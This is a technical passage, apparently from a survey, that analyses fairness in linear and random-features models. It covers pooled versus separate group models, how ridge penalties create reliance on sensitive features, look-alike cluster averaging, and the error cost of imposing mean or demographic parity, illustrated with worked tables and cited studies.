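| 80 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| 125 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Near 100 examples, an exact fit is barely possible. The training data vary only slightly along some directions, so the model needs very large weights along them to reproduce the noise. With far fewer examples, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest norm has moderate weights. Having far more examples rules out an exact fit, and the noise averages out. Group 1's risk is 3 with 50 examples, and it takes more than 133 to bring the risk below that.

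A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. If the training error is an average over examples, the best penalty here is λ = φ/t. With this penalty, the same theory gives excess risks of 2.56 for group 1 and 2.00 for group 2 when the groups are equally large, and 1.90 and 2.57 when group 1 supplies 80% of the data. Extra data now helps the group that receives it, so the larger group's disadvantage came from fitting the noise exactly, not from training separate models.

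### What happens when the same groups share a model

In the example above, the two groups together have as many examples as features, so an unpenalised pooled model would be exactly at its threshold, with unbounded risk for both groups. The separate models are well away from theirs. With other amounts of data, pooling may do less harm or may help.

Suppose there are half as many examples, so that φ = 4 for each separate model and φ = 2 for the pooled one. The groups are equally large, and their true weight vectors differ by an independent random vector of squared length 1. The pooled model's error in its weights, measured as a squared length, has three parts:

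| Source of error in the pooled weights | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen directions | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fitting the other group's rule | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fitted noise | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 2.125 | 2.625 |
| Multiplied by feature variance (excess risk) | 4.25 | 2.63 |

Separate models would have excess risks of 3.33 for group 1 and 2.58 for group 2. Pooling therefore raises group 1's risk by 0.92 and group 2's by only 0.04, and the gap between them grows from 0.75 to 1.63, an amplification ratio of about 2.2. Group 2's features vary less, so the model needs larger weights to fit the noise in that group's outcomes. Any error in those weights adds twice as much to group 1's risk as to group 2's, because group 1's features have twice the variance.

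Subramonian and colleagues plot the three measures for groups of equal size with these same variances, signals and noise. In their diagram for ridge regression with no projections and almost no penalty, the observed gap peaks at φ = 1. The amplification ratio is above 1 for every φ shown, and is highest at φ = 1 and at very small φ.

The high ratio at small φ is misleading. With unlimited data, the separate models are perfect, so the expected gap is zero and the ratio is infinite. The pooled model has to compromise between two rules, but its excess risks are only 0.22 and 0.44. At φ = 2 the ratio is only 2.2, although the observed gap is seven times as wide as with unlimited data. The ratio therefore needs to be read alongside the risks. Because the pooled model has to compromise even with unlimited data, pooling can reduce accuracy without any overparameterisation.

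With random projections, the gaps also depend on the number of parameters. Each separate model has half the data, so with enough features it reaches its threshold with half as many parameters as the pooled model. In the diagrams, the expected gap then peaks at ψ = 0.5, where pooling narrows the gap, and the observed gap peaks at ψ = 1, where pooling widens it. An auditor who compared the two designs at only one model size could therefore find either effect.

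For very large models, the outcome depends on φ. When features outnumber examples, the ratio settles above 1. When examples outnumber features, the observed gap falls as the model grows and then levels off, except near φ = 1, where it rises and can remain very wide.

### More peaks when groups differ in scale

A pooled model's risk can peak more than once as the number of parameters grows. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) studies groups that share one true rule and have no noise in their outcomes, but whose features differ greatly in scale. If group 1's features vary far more than group 2's, risk peaks when the number of parameters is close to the number of group 1's examples, and again when it equals the total number of examples. With several groups on widely different scales, each can add a peak.

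Experiments with images of digits and everyday objects confirmed this, using artificial outcomes and shrinking one group's pixel values. In training sets of 500 images, the extra peak moved as predicted when the number of images from group 1 rose from 125 to 250 to 375. A developer who enlarges a pooled model to reduce error may therefore see the error rise at some sizes before it falls again.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob draw a lesson about fairness from how one group's error can be many times the other's. In their main case, this ratio is weak evidence about fairness. Group 2's errors are smaller than group 1's, but its outcomes also vary less by exactly the same factor, so both groups have the same error relative to the spread of their own outcomes. This problem does not affect the finding about where the peaks occur.

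### Ridge penalties and early stopping

Subramonian and colleagues also varied the ridge penalty, with φ = 0.75 and equal noise in both groups. The amplification ratio was close to 1 under a strong penalty. As the penalty fell, the ratio rose above 1 and levelled off for models with more parameters than examples, but fell below 1 for smaller models. Near ψ = 1, the ratio first fell below 1 and then rose above it, so an intermediate penalty narrowed the gap most.

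A ratio of 1 under a strong penalty is not a sign of success, because an extreme penalty makes every model, pooled or separate, predict zero for everyone. In the worked example, the excess risks would then be 4 and 3, leaving a gap of 1 under both designs.

Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent starts with small weights and takes time to build up large ones. The theory treats training for time t as equivalent to a penalty of 1/t. This is an approximation, but earlier work proves that the resulting risk is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge regression. Subramonian and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty or stopping time using both overall error and amplification on held-out data. This requires training separate models for comparison, even if the organisation intends to use only the pooled one.

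### Coloured digits and a minority with extra features

To test the theory on a neural network, Subramonian and colleagues used Colored MNIST, in which each handwritten digit is randomly coloured red or green. The network classified each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. In the training data, 5% of red digits and 25% of green digits had the wrong label.

As training continued, the error gap between red and green digits became much wider with separate networks than with one pooled network. The separate green network had only unreliable labels to learn from, while the pooled network could apply what it learned from red digits to green ones. The theory predicts that pooling would narrow the gap, but we would expect this even without the theory, since colour has nothing to do with a digit's shape. When both colours had 5% wrong labels, the pooled network's gap shrank and levelled off as the network grew,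 also as predicted.

The second test, on synthetic data, is closer to the problem of unseen directions that arises when a designer removes a single feature. One group supplied 90% of the data, and both groups followed the same rule. Some features varied in both groups, while others varied in the minority but were always zero in the majority. The majority's examples therefore contained no information about the weights on those features, and the pooled model had to learn them from the minority's 10% of the data.

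The model size at which the minority's risk peaked depended on φ. With few shared features and some values of φ below 1, the minority's risk also stayed above the majority's however large the model became. This supports Sagawa's finding that a larger model may leave a minority with higher error, but the cause is different. Here the extra features affect the outcome, and the model has too few examples to learn how. In Sagawa's data, the spurious features were informative only about the attribute, and the model relied on them too much.

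### When a small group gains from pooling

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, analyse a similar solvable model for yes-or-no outcomes. Each group is a cloud of points with its own centre, spread and linear rule for determining outcomes, and a single linear classifier serves both groups. Their calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which lacks a full proof here, but the results agree with their simulations. Unlike Subramonian's theory, the model does not vary the number of parameters separately from the number of features, so it cannot show the effect of model size. It does vary the similarity of the two rules and the groups' positions.

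Accuracy can differ between groups even if they share a rule or are the same size. With a shared rule, the smaller group can have much lower accuracy if the label is correlated with group membership, especially when data are scarce. With groups of equal size, accuracy differs if one group is more spread out. A tightly clustered group sometimes has the higher accuracy even when it makes up only 10% of the data.

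Pooling does better in the comparison with separate training than in the worked example. When one group supplied 10% of the data and the rules were similar enough, the pooled classifier was more accurate for that group than one trained on that group alone. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this positive transfer. The larger group also benefited at intermediate amounts of data, but not once it had plenty of its own. With very small datasets, pooling could lower the smaller group's accuracy.

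Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, support pooling for regression when the rule is the same in every group and only the average features differ. They compare a pooled ridge regression with weighted averages of models trained on each group. If the true weights are random and every model has its best penalty, the pooled model has the lower risk. An average can put all its weight on one group's model, so the result also covers separate models, at least for the test population they study, whose features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Without a penalty, the averaged models have lower risk only when the pooled model is at its threshold, as it was in the worked example with equal groups and φ = 2.

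If the groups' rules are similar but not identical, a designer can choose something in between. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues train one network per group but add a charge of

(γ/2) · ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

for differences between the networks' weights W₁ and W₂. With γ = 0 the networks are separate, and with a very large γ they become a single pooled one. In their model, an intermediate γ brought the two groups' accuracies closest together without lowering the larger group's. The same value also came close to minimising several measures of unfairness at once, whereas reweighting the examples required a different setting for each measure. A small test on CelebA gave similar results. The coupled networks still need to know each person's group to decide which network to use, so they face the same legal obstacles as fully separate models.

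## Many sensitive features at once: penalising them or averaging them

An organisation may hold hundreds of sensitive features about each person, such as medical codes, languages spoken and details of family background. It can keep them all and use a ridge penalty to keep their weights small, or replace each person's values with an average over similar people. The penalty can make a model use sensitive features that have no effect on the outcome. Averaging can reduce error even when the features do affect the outcome.

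### Measuring reliance on sensitive features

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression on 2d features. The outcome depends on half of them, x, through y = θ*·x + noise. The other half, s, have true weights of zero but correlate with x. Some of the variation in s cannot be predicted from x, unlike that of an attribute that other features fully determine. Their main example is a photograph of a boat (x) against a blue background (s), but they note that s can also stand for protected information. Here, x denotes the causal features and s the sensitive ones.

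To measure how much a model f relies on s, they give it one person's sensitive features together with a stranger's causal features, x̃. Reliance is the covariance between the resulting prediction and the first person's outcome:

C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y).

The stranger's features are unrelated to the first person, so any covariance must come through s. C is zero if the model puts no weight on s. It can also be zero when the model does put weight on s, if the weighted sum is unrelated to the outcome.

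C limits how accurately a model can predict outcomes for people whose causal and sensitive features are unrelated, although it is not itself a group risk. If predictions and outcomes both have mean 0 and variance 1 for these people, the model's squared error on them is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). When C = 0.6, the error is at least 0.4.

### Without a penalty

With at least as many examples as features, unpenalised regression normally has a unique solution. Its weights equal the true weights plus an error caused by noise in the training outcomes. This error averages zero, so the average weight on every sensitive feature and the average C are both zero. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that C is close to zero in a single training run if examples greatly outnumber features.

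*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes how a single run can still go wrong. It concerns linear probes, regressions used to estimate a quantity from a language model's internal activations. A feature that is unrelated to the target in the population usually has some chance covariance with it in the sample. Unpenalised regression divides this covariance by the feature's variance, so a feature that barely varies can get a very large weight. A ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor above a minimum. Bombari and Mondelli's single-run result assumes that no direction in feature space has very low variance. A medical code that applies to one person in a thousand might break that assumption.

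### How a penalty creates reliance

A ridge penalty reduces these chance errors, but it also moves weight from causal features to sensitive ones. Theorem 1 gives the amount when the numbers of examples and features are both large and of similar size. C is then close to

θ*ᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ*,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all 2d features, θ* now includes the zero weights on s, and P keeps only the entries for s. The effective penalty τ solves

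1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · trace[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ].

The trace is roughly the number of features the model fully uses. τ plays the same role as the effective penalty κ does for separately trained models.

The formula becomes much simpler if every feature has variance 1, the true weights have length 1, and each causal feature has correlation α with one sensitive feature and none with the rest. A short calculation then gives

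C = τα² / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

This is zero at τ = 0, peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), and falls back towards zero as τ grows.

The reliance arises because the penalty shrinks weights more along directions in which the features vary less. For example, if a causal feature has a true weight of 1 and its sensitive partner has a true weight of 0, their weights (1, 0) are the sum of ½(1, 1) and ½(1, −1), whose second entries cancel. If α = 0.5, the features have variance 1.5 along (1, 1) but only 0.5 along (1, −1), so the penalty multiplies the two parts by 1.5/(1.5 + τ) and 0.5/(0.5 + τ). At τ = 0.87 these factors are 0.63 and 0.37, so the second entries no longer cancel. The weights become 0.50 on the causal feature and 0.13 on the sensitive one.

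### Interpolation has the same effect

A model that fits its training data exactly can rely on sensitive features in this way even as the explicit penalty λ falls to zero. When features outnumber examples, τ stays positive, because the minimum-norm solution also prefers short weight vectors. If φ = 2d/n is the number of features per example, the calculation gives

τ² − (φ − 2)τ − (φ − 1)(1 − α²) = 0.

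When there are twice as many features as examples, τ = √(1 − α²), the value at which reliance peaks. The table shows the results for α = 0.5.

| Features per example | Effective penalty τ | Average weight on a causal feature (true weight 1) | Average weight on its sensitive partner (true weight 0) | Reliance C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.042 |
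| 2 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 8.77 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.023 |

The fall in C beyond two features per example is misleading because every weight is shrinking. The sensitive weight keeps growing relative to the causal weight, from 27% of it with two features per example to 46% with ten, and approaches α, or 50%. *Pretty Linear Liars* gives the general rule that, under a very large penalty, each feature's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target, even if the feature has no effect on the target.

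Relying on sensitive features raises a model's risk on groups that differ from the training population. Suppose that φ = 2, the noise has variance 0.25, and the causal and sensitive features have a correlation of 0.5 in the training data. The minimum-norm model's excess risk is then 0.72 for people like those in the training data. Extending the calculation to a new group gives 0.79 if the features are uncorrelated in that group and 0.86 if their correlation is −0.5.

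### Accuracy against reliance

Bombari and Mondelli's Proposition 5.3 concerns models with more examples than features. A small penalty λ always lowers test error compared with no penalty, and too large a penalty raises it. If the causal features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, reliance is never negative and rises until λ reaches some value. Given enough examples, the λ that minimises test error is below that value, so a developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy ends up with a model that uses the sensitive features.

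This happens because s is informative about x. When the data are too noisy to estimate the causal weights accurately, s helps predict the outcome if new people resemble those in the training data. In the example with α = 0.5 and noise variance 0.25, the proposition requires about 11 examples per feature, but the trade-off also appears with far fewer.

The next table adds a blind model that receives only the causal features, a comparison Bombari and Mondelli do not make. The figures are again calculated for α = 0.5.

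| Examples | Penalty | Excess risk, aware | Reliance, aware | Excess risk, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two per feature | None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two per feature | Best for each model | 0.16 | 0.043 | 0.08 |
| One per two features | Almost none | 0.72 | 0.067 | Unbounded |
| One per two features | Best for each model | 0.59 | 0.061 | 0.39 |

With two examples per feature (counting all 2d features), the best penalty cuts the aware model's excess risk by a third but creates reliance. With one example per two features, reliance is already at its peak without a penalty, so adding a penalty lowers both error and C, but the sensitive weight still grows from 27% to about 35% of the causal weight.

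The blind model's risk is unbounded because deleting half the features puts it exactly at its interpolation threshold. With a suitable penalty, the blind model has the lower risk because the sensitive features add no information about the outcome beyond what the causal features provide. In this setting, an organisation that knows which features are causal can remove the others and avoid the trade-off. In practice, organisations often do not know which features are causal, and the causal features may be too noisy for the others to be redundant.

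### Gaussian data, coloured digits and photographs

Bombari and Mondelli tested the theory on synthetic data with 400 causal and 400 sensitive features. With 1,000 or 2,000 examples, reliance approached zero as the penalty λ became small, peaked at around λ = 1, and fell at larger penalties. At around λ = 0.1, increasing the penalty reduced test error but raised reliance. This was the predicted trade-off, although the data had far fewer examples per feature than Proposition 5.3 requires.

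The same pattern appeared in images of zeros and ones from MNIST, after about 93% of the zeros were coloured blue and 93% of the ones red. Reliance on colour peaked at around λ = 10, and weakening the link between digit and colour lowered it at every penalty. Reliance still approached zero under a small penalty, even though each image had roughly 2,000 input values and the training sets contained only 1,000 or 2,000 images. This is probably because images of two simple digits vary along far fewer than 2,000 directions.

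The theory also predicts which sensitive features a penalised model will use. Bombari and Mondelli prove an upper bound on C that rises as x explains more of s and as the variance of s becomes more concentrated in one direction. They treat this concentration as a measure of simplicity. Birthplace, language and religion might form a simple pattern if they usually occur together. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so it would pick up such a pattern early in training.

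They tested this on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They treated the central square of each image as the causal part and the surrounding frame as the part that should not matter. Adding random noise to the frame spread its variance over more directions, and reliance on the frame fell.

This is weaker evidence about simplicity than it seems, because noise also makes the frame less informative about the centre. The synthetic test has a similar problem, because raising the variance of one sensitive feature also strengthened its correlation with the only causal feature that mattered. The correlation is 0.87 at a variance of 2 and 0.98 at a variance of 15.

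In both tests, greater reliance was associated with lower error on ordinary test data, but with higher error when the researchers broke the link between the causal and sensitive parts.

### The implicit penalty in large non-linear models

The same effect occurs in a model with many more parameters than examples, even if the data have few features. In a random-features model, the first layer multiplies the 2d features by a fixed random matrix and applies a non-linear function, such as tanh, to each result. Training adjusts only the p weights in the second layer.

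Theorem 2 shows that when p is much larger than n, this model makes almost the same predictions as a linear ridge regression with penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n) · μ̃²/μ₁² + (2d/(μ₁²p)) · λ.

Here μ₁ is the size of the function's linear part and μ̃² measures the rest. The first term is positive even when λ = 0, so a large non-linear model that fits its training data exactly behaves like a penalised linear model, including in how it relies on sensitive features.

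The non-linear parts of the first layer's output are nearly unrelated across examples, so the model can use them to fit each training outcome separately, with almost no effect on its predictions for anyone else. They add a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of dot products between training examples, just as a ridge penalty does.

Once p is large enough, adding parameters does not increase the first term. More training examples reduce it, and so does a more nearly linear activation function. Bombari and Mondelli checked this with 20,000 random features, 2,000 examples and 800 original features. A linear model with that much data has no reliance on average when λ = 0. With tanh, the implicit penalty was about 0.05 and reliance was clearly positive. With a nearly linear activation function, the penalty was about 0.005 and reliance was close to zero.

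Theorem 2 does not cover two-layer networks in which both layers are trained, but these behaved similarly. On the coloured digits and the photographs, they still relied substantially on colour and background when there was almost no penalty.

These results complicate the case for strong penalties. In the theory of pooled and separate models, a strong penalty brought bias amplification close to its neutral level of 1. Here, a moderate penalty can increase the use of sensitive features. The two measures can disagree because bias amplification is based on differences in error between groups, while the use of sensitive features is about how much the predictions depend on them.

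### Replacing sensitive features with cluster averages

Javanmard and Mirrokni (2023), in *Anonymous Learning via Look-Alike Clustering*, study averaging as a way to protect privacy. In their model the sensitive features do affect the outcome. The method has three steps:

1. Sort people into clusters, for example by their non-sensitive features.
2. Replace each person's sensitive features with the averages for that person's cluster.
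3. Train a minimum-norm regression on the altered data.

The analyst who trains the model never sees an individual's sensitive features. If every cluster has at least m members, at least m people share each set of sensitive values, a standard called m-anonymity. But the protection is weak in a uniform cluster, because the average reveals any value that all the members share, such as their religion.

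Javanmard and Mirrokni calculate overall risk when the numbers of examples and features are large and the number of clusters is fixed. Outcomes are a linear function of d features plus noise with variance σ², and p of the features are sensitive. Within a cluster, each feature varies independently around the cluster's centre with variance 1. The result depends on four quantities:

- φ = d/n, all features per example,
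- φ₀ = (d − p)/n, non-sensitive features per example,
- r, the length of the vector of true weights on the sensitive features,
- ρ, the share of r² that lies along the directions of the cluster centres.

If examples outnumber features, the overall risks, including the unavoidable noise, are

- individual values: σ²/(1 − φ),
- cluster averages: (σ² + r²)/(1 − φ₀) − ρr².

Averaging hides the differences between people in the same cluster, so the effect of those differences on the outcome, which has variance r², acts as additional noise. But the model has only a few cluster averages to fit instead of p separate features, so φ₀ replaces φ in the denominator.

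The risk formula subtracts ρr² because Javanmard and Mirrokni train on averages but test the model on new people's own sensitive features, an assumption that matters for privacy. If only averages are available at prediction time too, the risk is instead (σ² + r²)/(1 − φ₀).

The table applies these formulas with φ = 0.9, φ₀ = 0.4, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3. The last column is a further calculation for a model that has no intercept and drops the sensitive features. It assumes three equal-sized clusters that differ only in their sensitive features and have perpendicular centres of length 5.

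| r | Individual values | Averages in training only | Averages in training and prediction | Sensitive features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 54.2 |

In this case, training on averages gives a lower risk than training on individual values when r is below about 2.5. Averages also do better than removal because they preserve the differences between clusters.

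### When averaging lowers error

Averaging also changes the amount of data at which a minimum-norm model reaches its interpolation threshold. The paper's main simulations used 500 features, 200 of them sensitive. The model trained on individual values reached its threshold at 500 examples, while the model trained on averages reached it at 300. Averaging therefore greatly reduces error near 500 examples but greatly increases it near 300.

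If all the features outnumber the examples but the non-sensitive ones alone do not, Javanmard and Mirrokni prove that averaging cannot raise the risk when the clusters are equally large and

r²/σ² ≤ [1 + 1/(φ − 1) − 1/(1 − φ₀)] / [1/(1 − φ₀) + 1/φ − 1].

With φ = 2 and φ₀ = 0.3, the right-hand side is about 0.62, so r can be up to 0.78 times σ. Under this condition, averaging helps whatever the other quantities are, but it may also help when r is larger.

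When the non-sensitive features also outnumber the examples, averaging the sensitive features helps if the non-sensitive ones have large enough true weights. Averaging removes the individual sensitive features, so the training examples cover a fraction 1/φ₀ of the non-sensitive directions instead of 1/φ. With φ = 4 and φ₀ = 2, coverage rises from a quarter to a half.

Javanmard and Mirrokni explain the benefit of averaging as regularisation, since it stops the model from fitting weak signals that it cannot distinguish from noise. But they compare only unpenalised models, and a ridge penalty can have the same effect without discarding information. Suppose that φ = 0.9, φ₀ = 0.4 and σ² = 1, the true weight vectors for the sensitive and non-sensitive features each have length 1, and there are no real clusters, so that averaging erases the sensitive features. Without a penalty, erasing them cuts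 the risk from 10 to 3.3. With the best penalty for each model, the risk is 1.9 using individual values and 2.5 without them. Averaging may still be worthwhile for privacy, but in this example it is less accurate than using individual values with a well-chosen penalty.

The simulations matched the formulas closely. Another test used a non-linear model of success rates, with 200 examples and 180 features. Averaging again reduced error when the sensitive features had weak effects. All the data were artificial. The main formulas assume that the analyst knows the true clusters, but Javanmard and Mirrokni prove that small clustering errors raise the risk only slightly if the model is far enough from its threshold.

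### What averaging does to each group

Javanmard and Mirrokni report only overall risk, so they do not show which groups gain or lose. If the groups of interest are the clusters, the paper's formulas can be used to calculate each cluster's risk. Training on averages gives every cluster the same risk when examples outnumber the non-sensitive features. Otherwise, smaller clusters tend to have higher risk, because there is less evidence about their average outcomes.

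In an example with φ = 4 and φ₀ = 2, the clusters contain 80% and 20% of people. Their centres are perpendicular and have length 5, and the sensitive features raise the average outcome in each cluster by 2. The model trained on individual values underpredicts outcomes by an average of 0.25 in the large cluster and 0.67 in the small one. Training on averages reduces these errors to 0.10 and 0.33, and the risk gap from 0.38 to 0.10.

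Groups that cut across clusters may do much worse. In the school example, membership of group 1 lowers a pupil's mark by 8. Suppose that 90% of a cluster belongs to group 0 and 10% to group 1, and that the school has only cluster averages when it predicts marks. Every pupil in the cluster then has a group label of 0.1, so even a model with the correct coefficient of −8 subtracts 0.8 marks from everyone. It underpredicts group 0 by 0.8 marks and overpredicts group 1 by 7.2, so pupils in the cluster's minority group get the larger error.

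## What equal predictions or equal errors cost

Ridge penalties and cluster averages change the gap between groups only as a side effect. A designer can instead impose a fairness criterion directly, such as mean parity or equal group risk, but this adds error. How much error mean parity adds depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to use the sensitive attribute to make the correction.

### The smallest price of mean parity

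Let Δ be the most accurate linear predictor's average prediction for group 1 minus its average for group 0. Group 1 makes up a share p of the population and group 0 the remaining share q. If each person's prediction changes by an amount d that is linear in the model's inputs, mean squared error rises by exactly the average of d², because the most accurate linear predictor's errors are uncorrelated with all of its inputs. Mean parity requires the average of d to be lower in group 1 than in group 0 by exactly Δ.

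An aware model needs only one constant per group. It lowers every prediction in group 1 by qΔ and raises every prediction in group 0 by pΔ, which adds

p(qΔ)² + q(pΔ)² = pqΔ².

No cheaper change exists, since any variation in d within a group adds error without narrowing the gap.

A blind model can only change its weights on the other features. Let δ be the vector of differences between the two groups' average features, and let W be the covariance matrix of the features within groups, averaged over the groups by size. Adding a vector v to the weights changes the gap by v·δ, which must equal −Δ. If the intercept keeps the overall average prediction fixed, the squared error rises by

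pqΔ² + vᵀWv.

The new term is the variation that the correction creates inside each group. It is smallest when v = −ΔW⁻¹δ/m, where

m = δᵀW⁻¹δ,

and it then equals Δ²/m. Mean parity without the attribute therefore costs

Δ²(pq + 1/m).

The number m is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the group means. It measures how far apart the means are relative to the spread within groups. With one feature, it is the squared difference in means divided by the within-group variance. With several uncorrelated features, it is the sum of these ratios across features.

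For equal groups and Δ = 1, the aware correction adds 0.25 to the error. The next table shows how much the blind correction adds, and how often a person's group could be identified from the features if they were normally distributed with the same covariance in both groups.

| m | Group guessed correctly | Cost without the attribute | Multiple of the aware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1.25 | 5 |
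| 4 | 84% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 16 | 98% | 0.3125 | 1.25 |

For a given gap, blind parity adds nearly as little error as aware parity only when the proxies together nearly identify the group. No single proxy has to be strong. For example, sixteen uncorrelated features that each separate the group means by one within-group standard deviation give m = 16.

### Different starting points

A blind model and an aware model often start with different gaps between the groups, so comparing how much error each model gains when its gap is closed can mislead. In the school example, the aware model predicts a difference of 11 marks between the groups, and the blind model predicts 5. The within-group variance of x is 0.75, so m = 1/0.75.

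| Model | Squared error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| Aware | 0 |
| Blind | 12 |
| Aware, with mean parity | 30.25 |
| Blind, with mean parity | 37 |

Mean parity raises the aware model's error by 30.25 and the blind model's by only 25, but the blind model still ends up less accurate because its error was 12 higher to begin with. The blind model has only one feature, so it can reach parity only by predicting the same mark for every pupil. The corrected aware model still predicts different marks for pupils in the same group.

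*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) splits pqΔ² into three parts. The direct part comes from the attribute's own coefficient, the indirect part comes from group differences in the other features, and the interaction part reflects whether the first two reinforce or offset each other. For the aware school model, these parts are 16, 2.25 and 12, for a total of 30.25. Dropping the attribute removes the direct and interaction parts, but the indirect part grows from 2.25 to 6.25 because the coefficient on x rises from 3 to 5.

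Their main concern is full demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of predictions to match. If the features are normally distributed and both groups share the same slopes, the best aware solution standardises the predictions within each group, then gives every group the same mean and spread. Calculating its cost from their formulas gives

pqΔ² + pq(s₁ − s₀)²,

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the original predictions in the two groups. With equal groups, Δ = 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, full parity costs 0.5, twice as much as mean parity. A designer can also stop part of the way. Closing half of each difference costs a quarter as much as closing all of it, because the cost grows with the square of the correction.

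### A small gap can be expensive to remove

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, prove a version of the blind result that also covers non-linear predictors. The minimum cost is pqΔ²/R², where R² is the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain. For linear predictors, R² = pqm/(1 + pqm), so the minimum cost is Δ²(pq + 1/m). This minimum never exceeds the variance of the original predictions, because giving everyone the same prediction achieves mean parity.

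Parity can add a lot of error even when the features carry little information about the group and the gap in predictions is small. In their simulations, outcomes depended on six features, and the average features of one group, 40% of the population, were shifted slightly. In one case, the shift ran along the direction that determined the outcome and was so small that the features explained only 1% of the variance in group membership. The gap in predictions was 0.2, but removing it without the attribute raised the error by 1.01, almost as much as the variance that the features could predict. By the aware formula, the same correction would raise the error by 0.24 · 0.2², or about 0.01. When the shift ran along a direction that had no effect on the outcome, there was no gap and parity added no error.

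The blind model has to close the gap along the direction in which the groups differ. If that direction also predicts the outcome, and the groups overlap almost completely, closing a small average difference discards most of the useful signal for everyone.

In practice, a designer has to build the correction from an estimated group score. Hounzinhin and colleagues show that subtracting the right multiple of any score correlated with the group removes the gap. If the original predictor is optimal, this raises the mean squared error by pqΔ²/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the score and true membership. A poor score makes parity appear to require a larger increase in error than it does, even if the score is calibrated. In one of their examples, correcting with a calibrated score that misses an interaction between two features raises the error by 1, while the minimum increase is 0.5.

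A trained model is never exactly the best predictor, so the change in error has an extra term that can be positive or negative. The method therefore fits the model and the group score on one set of people, estimates the change in error on another, and checks the estimate on a third. An earlier version, which estimated the change from the training data, gave 0.79 in a small-sample simulation where the true figure was 1.01.

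They applied the method to a neural network that predicts pupils' answers to mathematics questions on the Eedi platform, comparing pupils eligible for financial support with those who are not. The increase in error for new classes fell within the predicted interval in all five splits of the data, and the correction removed most of the gap for new classes in four of them. On another tutoring dataset, ASSISTments, the method gave no estimate for new schools because the group score carried no detectable information.

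### Whether parity is worth the price

Hounzinhin and colleagues doubt that mean parity, or equal average predictions across groups, is a sensible goal for a tutoring system. After they removed the group direction from a model of how pupils learn, the model predicted a difference of 0.0005 between the groups on Eedi, where measured performance differed by 0.085. A tutor that offers help when predicted success is low would then offer too little to the pupils who are behind. In their neural network, correcting the predictions raised the squared error by 0.021 on average. The correction systematically overestimates one group and underestimates the other, so this increase matters more than its size suggests.

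This objection depends on how the predictions are used. A college that admits applicants with high predicted marks would admit more of the lower-scoring group if it raised that group's predictions. If past discrimination distorted the recorded marks, the added squared error also overstates the real loss, because it measures accuracy against those distorted marks. The formulas show how much parity increases squared error, but a designer still has to decide whether squared error against the recorded outcome is the right quantity to minimise.

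### Correcting for a group that nobody recorded

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) considers designers who never observe the sensitive attribute, even in training. Its method fits a mixture model, which treats the population as a mix of unlabelled classes and gives each person a probability of belonging to each class. It then subtracts from every feature the part that these probabilities predict, and fits a linear or logistic model to the remainder. When there are more features than examples, it also selects a small subset of the features.

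Lin and Booth calculate that when a designer removes the true group's component from a single feature, the share of outcome variance that the model explains falls by pqΔ² divided by the total outcome variance. This is the loss in the aware case, since the calculation uses the true labels. They leave the effect of using estimated labels to future work, but the formula from Hounzinhin and colleagues can give that effect in a simple case.

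Suppose two equal groups have feature means one within-group standard deviation apart (m = 1). The outcome is the feature plus noise, each with variance 1 within groups. Before any correction, the model explains 56% of the outcome's variance. Removing the group component using true labels lowers this to 44%. Removing it using class probabilities inferred from the feature itself lowers it to about 1%, even if those probabilities are perfect.

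The gap between blind and aware parity shrinks slowly as the groups become better separated. By Lin and Booth's separation condition, guessing the group correctly for 95% of people requires two equal groups to have means about 3.3 standard deviations apart (m ≈ 10.8). At that distance, blind parity still adds 37% more error than aware parity does.

The method could look better than it is for two reasons. The classes that a mixture model finds need not correspond to race or sex, and without recorded labels nobody can check whether they do. For regression, Lin and Booth also choose the candidate estimate of the group that leaves the corrected predictions most correlated with the outcome. This favours estimates that can be removed with little loss of correlation, and these may be poor guesses at the group.

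Blindness can also make a fairness limit harder to meet with limited data. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) studies yes-or-no decisions where the difference between two groups' true-positive rates must stay below a tolerance α. Group labels are available during training, but a blind classifier cannot use them when making decisions. The best classifier under this limit is the ordinary one with a shifted decision boundary. The multiplier that sets the size of the shift stays bounded for an aware classifier as α approaches zero, but it can grow in proportion to 1/α for a blind one, which must rely on uncertain guesses about each person's group.

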